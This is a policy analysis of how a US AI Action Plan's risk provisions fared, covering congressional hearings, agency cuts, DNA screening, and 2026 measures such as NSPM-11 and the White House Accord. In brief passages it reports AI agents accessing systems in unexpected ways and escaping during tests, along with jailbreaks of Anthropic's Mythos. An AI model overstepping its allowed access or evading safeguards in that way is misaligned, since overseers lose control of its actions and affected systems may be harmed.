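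For the plan's first anniversary, GovCIO Media listed six of the most significant initiatives launched since July 2025. They included an effort to speed up science with AI, the export program, a chatbot platform for the military and faster permits for data centers. None of the six was about biosecurity, interpretability or incident response, although DARPA had announced AI Forge on June 1. The closest to a risk provision was USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and evaluate AI models. The list is one outlet's selection, but it gives some idea which parts of the plan got attention.

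The Wilson Center's auditors suggested that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. This would be inexpensive, since OSTP already coordinates the work and presumably knows the status of most of it. The report could list the responsible agency, the output so far, and the money and staff assigned. It could list classified work as under way without describing it. Outsiders could then distinguish secret programs from ones nobody had started, which was the main thing the audit couldn't do.

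### What Congress asked

Congress has held at least two hearings on the plan, and OSTP director Michael Kratsios was the only witness at both. The first took place in the Senate on September 10, 2025, seven weeks after the plan's release, and its official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). When Senator Ted Budd asked what progress he could point to, Kratsios mentioned the export program, AI education and an upcoming request for information about regulations that hinder AI, but none of the risk provisions.

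Two senators did ask about them. Lisa Blunt Rochester asked how the administration would use the expertise of a biopharmaceutical institute in her state, Delaware, to meet the plan's biosecurity goals. Kratsios replied that several agencies could already test language models for biological risks. He then said that using AI for breakthroughs in biology was more important. He did not mention the new DNA screening framework, which his office should have finished five weeks earlier.

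Kratsios was franker when John Hickenlooper asked how advanced AI evaluation was. "I think it is certainly not advanced enough", he said. He called the science of measuring models his number one priority for NIST, because people were arguing about what to evaluate before anyone had worked out how. NIST's later work matched that priority, and its work on measurement is among the better parts of the record.

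At the House hearing that followed on January 14, 2026, Kratsios testified that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). He summed up the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He did not list protection against misuse and other risks, which the plan calls a principle for all three of its pillars.

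Members asked about risk several times, mostly in general terms. Suhas Subramanyam asked what the government should do to reduce AI's risks, and Kratsios pointed to NIST and CAISI's work on evaluating models. George Whitesides asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Kratsios said that the government should fund researchers working on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. Whitesides spent the rest of his time objecting to cuts in research funding.

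Kratsios also told Sarah McBride that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He expected most industries to use smaller models adapted to particular jobs, and wanted NIST to work out how to measure those. His view of where AI will be used is reasonable, and it supports the plan's recommendation on guidelines for agencies. But his complaint about overemphasis is odd, because he oversees a plan with a whole heading on the national security risks of frontier models.

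Nobody at the House hearing asked about DNA screening or incident response, even though the House Science Committee's background paper described the plan's recommendations on both. One reason may be that CISA, which is responsible for much of the incident work, answers mainly to other committees. Members also had many other topics to cover, including state AI laws, chip exports and sexual images generated by the chatbot Grok.

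The questions would still have been worth asking. The DNA framework was more than five months overdue by then, and Kratsios could have been asked for a new date. Three weeks later, a CISA official disclosed that the AI-ISAC still existed only as a draft memo.

### Money and people

Kratsios oversees the plan but doesn't decide what agencies spend on it. "I have no control over the budgets of individual agencies", he told the Senate, in answer to a question about federal funds for states with AI laws. His office has some influence through the annual memo on research priorities that it writes with the White House budget office. In the memo for fiscal year 2027, it tells agencies to invest in interpretability, control, robustness and evaluation standards, according to his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee. The plan covers nearly the same subjects, so the memo is a step toward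 funding them. But the memo only guides agencies' budget requests, and Congress still has to provide the money.

The table shows what happened at four agencies with risk work. Most of the figures come from Democrats who were criticizing the administration. The cut to NIST is a proposal in the President's fiscal year 2026 budget request to Congress.

| Agency | Its part in the risk provisions | Money, staff and leadership |
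|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidelines, measurement science, standards for response teams | The request would have cut $325 million and more than 500 laboratory jobs; more than 400 employees fired by January 2026 |
| CAISI (part of NIST) | Model testing, and a share in many other tasks | One director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months; in October the administration reportedly planned to move three senior officials to the White House |
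| NSF | AI Forge, testbeds, the science of evaluation | More than $800 million in grants canceled by September 2025; more than a third of staff gone by January 2026 |
| CISA | Incident playbooks and information sharing | Short of staff in May 2026 and led by an acting director |

Haley Stevens, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, cited the NIST request in *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Action Plan* and argued that the cuts would hinder NIST's work on AI and weaken its cybersecurity and privacy standards. At the same hearing, Subramanyam gave the figures for staff losses at NIST and NSF. Senator Tammy Baldwin gave the figure for canceled grants in September. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) reported lawmakers' worries about how staff turnover would affect the plan.

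Kratsios told the House that he wasn't familiar with the firings at NIST. He defended the wider changes, saying that agencies, like companies, should have the team best suited to their goals. He also pointed to Tech Force, which temporarily brings technologists from private companies into government, and said that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest.

Some of those recruits could be very useful to CISA or CAISI. But a software engineer on a temporary assignment can't easily replace a NIST scientist who has spent ten years learning to design reliable measurements. The engineer will also leave when the assignment ends, and CAISI has already had trouble keeping people.

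Kratsios argued that the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI steady while trying to shrink the rest of the budget. That could be true even if Stevens's figures are right, because NIST does much besides AI. But a protected AI budget wouldn't necessarily help with all the risk provisions. Checking whether software can recognize a piece of smallpox DNA takes biologists as well as computer scientists, and an agency could easily count that work as biology rather than AI.

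Some observers expected staffing problems from the start. *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of short Brookings Institution commentaries, came out a week after the plan. In it, Raj Korpan wrote that the administration was "gutting" NSF, with more than 1,600 grants canceled, while giving it sweeping new tasks. Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could keep or attract enough key people after the administration had purged federal workers and demoralized those who stayed.

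Pell's warning has held up well for CAISI and CISA. Korpan's looks too pessimistic about the risk provisions, since NSF helped launch AI Forge and has funded testbeds, though NSF might have been able to do more if it had kept its former staff.

The clearest example of money for a risk provision is the $40 million for AI Forge. Much larger sums went to other parts of the government's AI work. The Partnership for AI Infrastructure, an industry coalition, told the Senate that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's 2025 budget law, contained $515 million for AI. Of this, $250 million was for the Defense Department, $150 million for the Energy Department and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The coalition called the money a down payment on the plan, but it was meant for things like building AI models and wasn't set aside specifically for the risk provisions.

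In January, Representative Scott Franklin, who sits on the committee that writes spending bills, asked Kratsios which infrastructure, computing and energy programs most needed steady funding if Congress was to support the plan. Kratsios named small nuclear reactors and the Genesis Mission. No member asked the same question about testing, biosecurity or incident response.

### NIST's screening duties

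The White House's DNA screening policy of November 2026 assigns duties to NIST without providing money for them, so those duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

The timing makes the problem worse. The policy came out five weeks into fiscal year 2027 and its phase-in ends ten days into fiscal 2028, so nearly all the preparation falls within fiscal 2027. The White House would normally have sent Congress its budget request for that year months before issuing the policy. Unless Congress adds money for this work, NIST will have to take people off other projects.

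An invented example gives a sense of how many people this might take. Suppose 40 suppliers apply for certification, and testing each one takes two specialists two weeks. That comes to 160 weeks of work for one person. If NIST spends the first half of the 340-day phase-in writing standards and verifying software, it has about 24 weeks left for the tests and needs seven specialists:

160 ÷ 24 ≈ 6.7

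If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overhead, the team costs $1.75 million, about half of 1 percent of the $325 million that the White House wanted to cut from NIST. But if NIST can spare only three people, the tests will take about 53 weeks and finish almost seven months late.

On these assumptions, the cost is trivial by federal standards, and finding the people is harder. The specialists need to understand both pathogens and software, and NIST would have to hire them within months, soon after firing hundreds of employees. The precedent is also discouraging, since NIST had not finished a similar job from Biden's 2023 order when Trump revoked the order.

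### Making CAISI permanent

The executive branch created CAISI on its own authority, and the Trump administration has already changed its name and responsibilities. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, wants Congress to establish it by law. He argued in January that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand new agency" for a long-term job. He also sees the center's tests as tools that regulators of particular industries could use instead of each inventing its own.

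The idea has support in both parties. In 2024, House and Senate committees approved bills to authorize a center of this kind. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said in September 2025 that they would reintroduce their bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, the chairman promised that his forthcoming Great American AI Act would also formalize the center.

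 AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported the same plan in its science policy news.

Kratsios has been friendly to these proposals without endorsing any of them. When Cantwell asked him in writing to commit to a law establishing CAISI, he promised to work with her on legislation about NIST. When Obernolte asked whether Congress needed to act, he called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and said it should concentrate on standards. He was more direct about its budget, telling Obernolte at a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

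The House Science Committee approved another bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, in both 2024 and 2025. It would direct NIST to support the development of technical standards for DNA screening, a legal duty that NIST would have had before the White House gave it one.

None of these bills is known to have become law, either alone or as part of a larger act. The National AI Initiative Act, which required NIST to write its AI Risk Management Framework, passed that second way in January 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization act. Kratsios offered the AI law to the Senate as a model because it put into statute much of what Trump had ordered in 2019.

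A law would make it harder for a president to close CAISI or change its job. It could also require the center to publish its results, which would have mattered in the autumn of 2026. But it wouldn't guarantee a budget, because Congress usually creates or authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another. CAISI could have a secure legal status and still have too few testers. Cantwell wrote in her question that the country needed to commit to "fully funding and resourcing" the center.

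### Work that needs little money

Defenders of the administration can reply that many of the risk provisions are cheap. Several call only for a document or a meeting, which agencies can pay for from their existing budgets, as Dean Ball argued about the plan as a whole. NIST has published drafts, run workshops and restarted its AI Consortium without any known special appropriation.

The reply is largely right about cost, but the low cost makes some of the gaps harder to excuse. CISA could revise its incident playbooks for very little, and there is no public sign that it has. OSTP could invite DNA suppliers to a meeting about fraudulent customers for even less. The Wilson Center's audit found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where the recommendation needed appropriations or lasting cooperation. The risk provisions don't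 fit that pattern neatly. AI Forge exists even though it needed millions of dollars, while the playbook revision, which required only a document, has not appeared.

Even work that needs little money takes the time of people who know the subject. The CISA staff who could write an AI playbook are probably the same people who respond to break-ins, and a short-staffed agency handles the break-ins first. This happened with cloud incidents, and CISA ended up writing its playbook for them while responding to one.

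More money would help most with ongoing work, such as testing new models and checking DNA suppliers. The playbooks and the suppliers' meeting would probably benefit more from a deadline and a named official. Congress could get both by asking CISA and OSTP at the next hearing.

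## Did the White House's 2026 security measures carry out the plan or replace it?

The 2026 measures partly carried out the plan and partly replaced it. The White House pursued several of the plan's aims, including better testing and research on keeping AI systems under control. But it gave most of the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), other security agencies and the AI companies, while the plan had given much of it to CAISI. Neither of the year's two presidential memoranda on AI and government security mentions the plan.

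| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Closest risk recommendation in the plan | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Policy Framework for AI | March 20 | None unless Congress acts | None | Congress |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Testing frontier models; sharing threat information | Treasury, NSA, CISA |
| Memorandum NSPM-11 | June 5 | Binds agencies | Testing, research on control and robustness, recruitment | Department of War, intelligence agencies, NSA |
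| Memorandum NSPM-12 | June | Binds agencies | Incident response, loosely | NSA and an interagency committee |
| Export control on Anthropic's Mythos/Fable | June | Binding | None | The administration |
| White House Accord | September 29 | Voluntary | Testing, loosely | The companies that signed |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | No known powers of its own | None | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence |

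### The March framework

The National Policy Framework is a list of laws that the White House wants Congress to pass. Carahsoft's *The American AI Action Plan* (2026), a technology vendor's summary, sorts the framework's proposals under seven headings: children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce, and the preemption of state AI laws. None is devoted to biosecurity, model testing, interpretability or incident response. The proposal in the summary that comes closest to a security measure would combat AI impersonation fraud against older people.

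The framework also opposes creating a new federal AI regulator and would leave regulation to existing agencies. That would still allow the bills that matter most to the plan's risk provisions. Congress could make CAISI permanent without creating a regulator, because CAISI tests models but doesn't regulate them. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department, an existing agency, enforce DNA screening.

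### The June order on frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after months of argument inside the administration. He had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

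The order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the voluntary process for this early access. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that when a model scores above a threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, its developer can work with the government to choose the partners that get it early. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

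Executive orders set deadlines for both the framework and the DNA screening policy. The White House finalized the framework two days after its 60-day deadline but missed the DNA screening deadline by fifteen months. A binding deadline evidently helps only when senior officials care about the subject, as they did about AI and hacking by the summer of 2026.

Two other parts of the order affect companies. One required Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which became Gold Eagle, and the other requires the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order also states that nothing in it should be read as authorizing compulsory AI licensing. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes this clause as "an explicit prohibition on mandatory AI licensing", which overstates it, because a later order or a statute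 could still create such licensing.

The order overlaps with the plan's recommendation on testing frontier models but is narrower. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while the recommendation also covered risks such as chemical and biological weapons.

Events after the plan probably did more than the plan to produce the order. Mondaq attributes the administration's change of approach to Anthropic's release of Mythos in April and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both systems are unusually good at cyber work, which would explain the order's focus on it.

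### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and make sure it works as intended. It binds those agencies, although much of it depends on funding from Congress. Trump gave most of the tasks a deadline of 90 or 120 days, either September 3 or October 3.

Several of the tasks resemble the plan's risk recommendations:

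- The NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The plan had put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models, with security agencies as partners.
- Agencies must give priority to research on AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The plan's research program covered control and robustness too, but also interpretability, which the memorandum never mentions.
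- The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The plan had asked CAISI to lead the evaluation of adversaries' systems.
- Agencies must use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit technical staff, and start building a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on.

The memorandum goes further than the plan by setting deadlines and requiring agencies to act where the plan only recommended it. But no published version of the testing methods is known. The memorandum allows for classified methods, so the agencies may have finished them on time without telling the public.

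Other parts of NSPM-11 match sections of the plan that are not about risk. The plan recommended a virtual proving ground for military AI and high-security data centers, and the memorandum calls for a test range and a roadmap for secure computing. The plan also recommended that defense officials, Homeland Security and CAISI help American developers protect their technology. NSPM-11 orders similar partnerships, which may include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, and defenses against "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on an American model's answers. It assigns this work to the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, but not to CAISI.

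The memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include both attacks and technical malfunctions, which has proved difficult in the guidance for civilian agencies. But the public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't assign the job to anyone. A classified annex, due by September 3, may assign it.

NSPM-11 also addresses a danger that the plan's risk bullets don't mention: a supplier might switch off or change a system that soldiers depend on. Contracts must prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, since no commander wants a tool to stop working during an operation, but it could also slow down repairs. If a company learned on a Friday night that its model sometimes ignores spending limits, it could fix the commercial version within hours, but the military version would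 have to wait for an official's approval. The agencies will need a way to approve urgent fixes at night, and the memorandum doesn't require one.

### NSPM-12

The second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), is about protecting the government's national security computer systems. It confirms the NSA director as the systems' national manager, re-establishes the committee that sets their security rules, and requires agencies to inventory them every year. It mentions AI only when it refers to NSPM-11. A commentary, Nextgov/FCW's *NSPM-12* (2026), fairly describes it as "not an AI policy memo by itself".

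NSPM-12's reporting rules may cover some AI incidents. The NSA director must propose thresholds for reporting security incidents, and agencies must then report every incident that meets them. An agency might therefore have to report damage by an AI agent to a classified network, even though the rules don't mention agents. The memorandum doesn't replace the plan's proposed update of CISA's playbooks for AI, because those playbooks cover civilian agencies' ordinary systems.

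The Wilson Center counts both memoranda, along with CAISI's evaluations, as the strongest public evidence that the administration carried out the plan's national security provisions. That is fair for much of NSPM-11 but too generous for NSPM-12, which replaces security rules from 1990 and 2022 and adapts a cybersecurity order that Trump signed before the plan. The White House would probably have issued a similar memorandum without the plan.

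### The export control on Anthropic

The June export control, which temporarily limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system, was the only one of these measures to restrict the use of a particular American model. People involved in the discussions told the Wilson Center that Anthropic's leaders had described the system to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon". The company's partners later warned about jailbreaks.

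The plan didn't recommend anything like this. Its sections on export controls are about chips and the machines that make them, and one of its aims was to get more countries to use American AI. The restriction could fall under the plan's general principle that the government should protect AI from misuse, but so could almost any security measure.

The restriction also addressed only part of the problem, because a jailbreak that gets past the model's safeguards works for an American criminal as well as a foreign one. Limiting foreign access makes sense as a way to reduce the risk while the company repairs the safeguards, and the measure was temporary. But in the same month, the President issued an order praising the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), so a developer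 could reasonably wonder which approach would apply to its next model.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, each company promised to set up internal controls that monitor what its AI can do, assign a team to run them, appoint an independent outside auditor, and create an independent committee to oversee the people doing the checks. Trump called the agreement morally binding.

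The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to judge the results.

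The Accord has little to do with any bullet in the plan, which didn't ask companies to hire auditors. It looks much more like a response to the summer's incidents with AI agents. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's.

The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's network, for example, the hospital's lawyers might ask why the developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. The Accord could therefore have some legal effect without a penalty clause. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding, but there is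 no public sign that it has done so.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renames AI "Super Intelligence", on the same day. It places no duties on companies and has no penalties. It gave the President's science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter think this provision could matter later, because Congress could use the new definition to widen or narrow the laws that rely on the present definition of AI. NSPM-11 also relies on the present definition.

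### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists Clayton's colleagues as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

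This looks like a rival to the arrangement in place since the plan came out, under which Kratsios's office coordinated the work. None of the four comes from that office, NIST or CISA. The force has no known legal powers of its own, but its members have considerable powers in their own jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive customers, which might include one that falsely claimed to have kept its promises under the Accord.

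The force handles the follow-up to the Accord, including the December meeting. At that meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The plan had called for the government to watch for unforeseen dangers from AI but did not assign the job to anyone. The force may be starting to do some of it.

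The task force has also discussed AI-powered cyberattacks. One obstacle to defending against them is that the 2015 law on sharing threat information was due to expire in December. The task force can recommend changes to companies' legal liability, but only Congress can renew or replace the law. If it lapses, the plan's recommendations on sharing information about AI threats will be harder to carry out, because companies' lawyers will have more reason to advise against sharing it.

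### CAISI's role

CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers but lost the lead role in government testing that the plan had given it. Under the June order, the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, is only consulted. This was still a small gain, as the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations only after the May draft, according to BGR. Three days after the order, Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, not including the Commerce Secretary.

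NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which had made CAISI's predecessor the main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing. CAISI still had similar instructions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, but he can't tell the NSA or the Pentagon to work through his department. The center's later leadership troubles weakened it further.

A developer can now have a model checked in three ways:

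| | CAISI agreement | June order | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | CAISI | Federal security agencies | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
| What they look for | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others | Cyber capabilities | Alignment in "critical areas", including unexpected access to computer systems |
| What the public learns | CAISI can publish results, but had stopped by November | The benchmark is classified | No known duty to publish |
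| Power to stop a release | None | None | The company decides |

Suppose a new model is mediocre at hacking but very good at explaining how to make a nerve agent. It would probably score below the order's threshold, so the government wouldn't ask for early access. The auditor might look at chemistry if the company counts it as a critical area. Only CAISI's agreement clearly covers the danger, and CAISI has lost staff and influence.

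There is still a good argument for giving the NSA more of the testing. Its experts know how foreign governments attack networks, and they can use classified intelligence that a civilian laboratory may not see. The order also gives test results a practical use that CAISI's are not known to have had, because a high enough score on the NSA's benchmark leads directly to a request for early access. The White House could have kept both advantages by having the NSA test for cyber risks and CAISI test for the others, roughly as the plan proposed.

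### Groundwork or a change of course

On one reading, the later measures expanded what the plan had started. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* treats the June order as consistent with earlier White House guidance, because the administration is still governing AI through cybersecurity, procurement and national security instead of a set of regulations. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, likewise describes the order as the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity.

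Whitford and Dress (2026) take the other view in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, a July article for the regulatory news service MLex. They wrote that the plan's emphasis on national security "seems prescient" after big advances in AI's cyber abilities and autonomy, but argued that the White House's approach to security problems "has veered from that policy document" and made the market uncertain.

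Others saw a change too. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) thinks the June order and NSPM-11 signal "a more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies were fairly unrestricted. Cameron (2026) makes the same point more strongly in the headline *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. National Law Review calls the June order the administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models. That overlooks the plan, which has a heading on this subject, and CAISI's tests, which had been public for eight months.

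The groundwork reading best explains NSPM-11. The memorandum's tasks are close to the plan's recommendations on testing, research and recruitment, and an administration that had already decided it wanted them could order them quickly. The reading also explains the aims of the June order, since both the order and the plan call for voluntary testing in partnership with developers. It explains less well why the White House gave the lead to other agencies.

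The MLex reading explains that change and, almost completely, the export control. The case for it has also become stronger since July. The Accord relies on auditors chosen by the companies, and the new force has taken over coordination from people who knew the plan well. A reader of the plan would not have predicted either development.

The March framework and NSPM-12 don't help decide between the readings, because the first is mostly about other subjects and the second is mostly routine maintenance of security rules. The other measures probably came about because officials responded to each new danger with whatever tool was most readily available. They turned to the NSA after Mythos showed how well a model could hack, used export law after partners reported jailbreaks, and asked company leaders for promises after agents escaped during tests. The plan would have been more useful in 2026 if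 CAISI had been large and secure enough for the White House to turn to it first.

### The President's view and the administration's defense

Trump does not sound more cautious about AI. He doesn't share experts' fears that it could escape human control, and he says its development can't be held back (iDNES.cz). In November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and wrote that only foolish leaders would turn down the riches it brings. In October he had posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old name "THE ENEMY" (Arnold & Porter). Agencies might well conclude from such statements that the President cares more about speed and terminology than about testing.

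His officials defend the measures more carefully. At the Accord's announcement, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House had defended the June order similarly, contrasting Biden's "top-down" approach with its own work "hand-in-hand with American industry" (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). The White House presents NSPM-11 as a way to give soldiers and intelligence officers advanced, secure and reliable AI (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)).

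The plan never proposed compulsory testing of private models, and the 2026 measures don't impose it. That is a good answer to the charge that the White House abandoned the plan's philosophy, but a weaker one to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which argues that the administration has undermined trust in its oversight of AI by gutting agencies and following contradictory impulses on regulation. Cooperation with companies works only if the government has enough experts to check what the companies report. The administration can choose voluntary oversight and still pay for those experts, and the plan itself recommended recruiting them.
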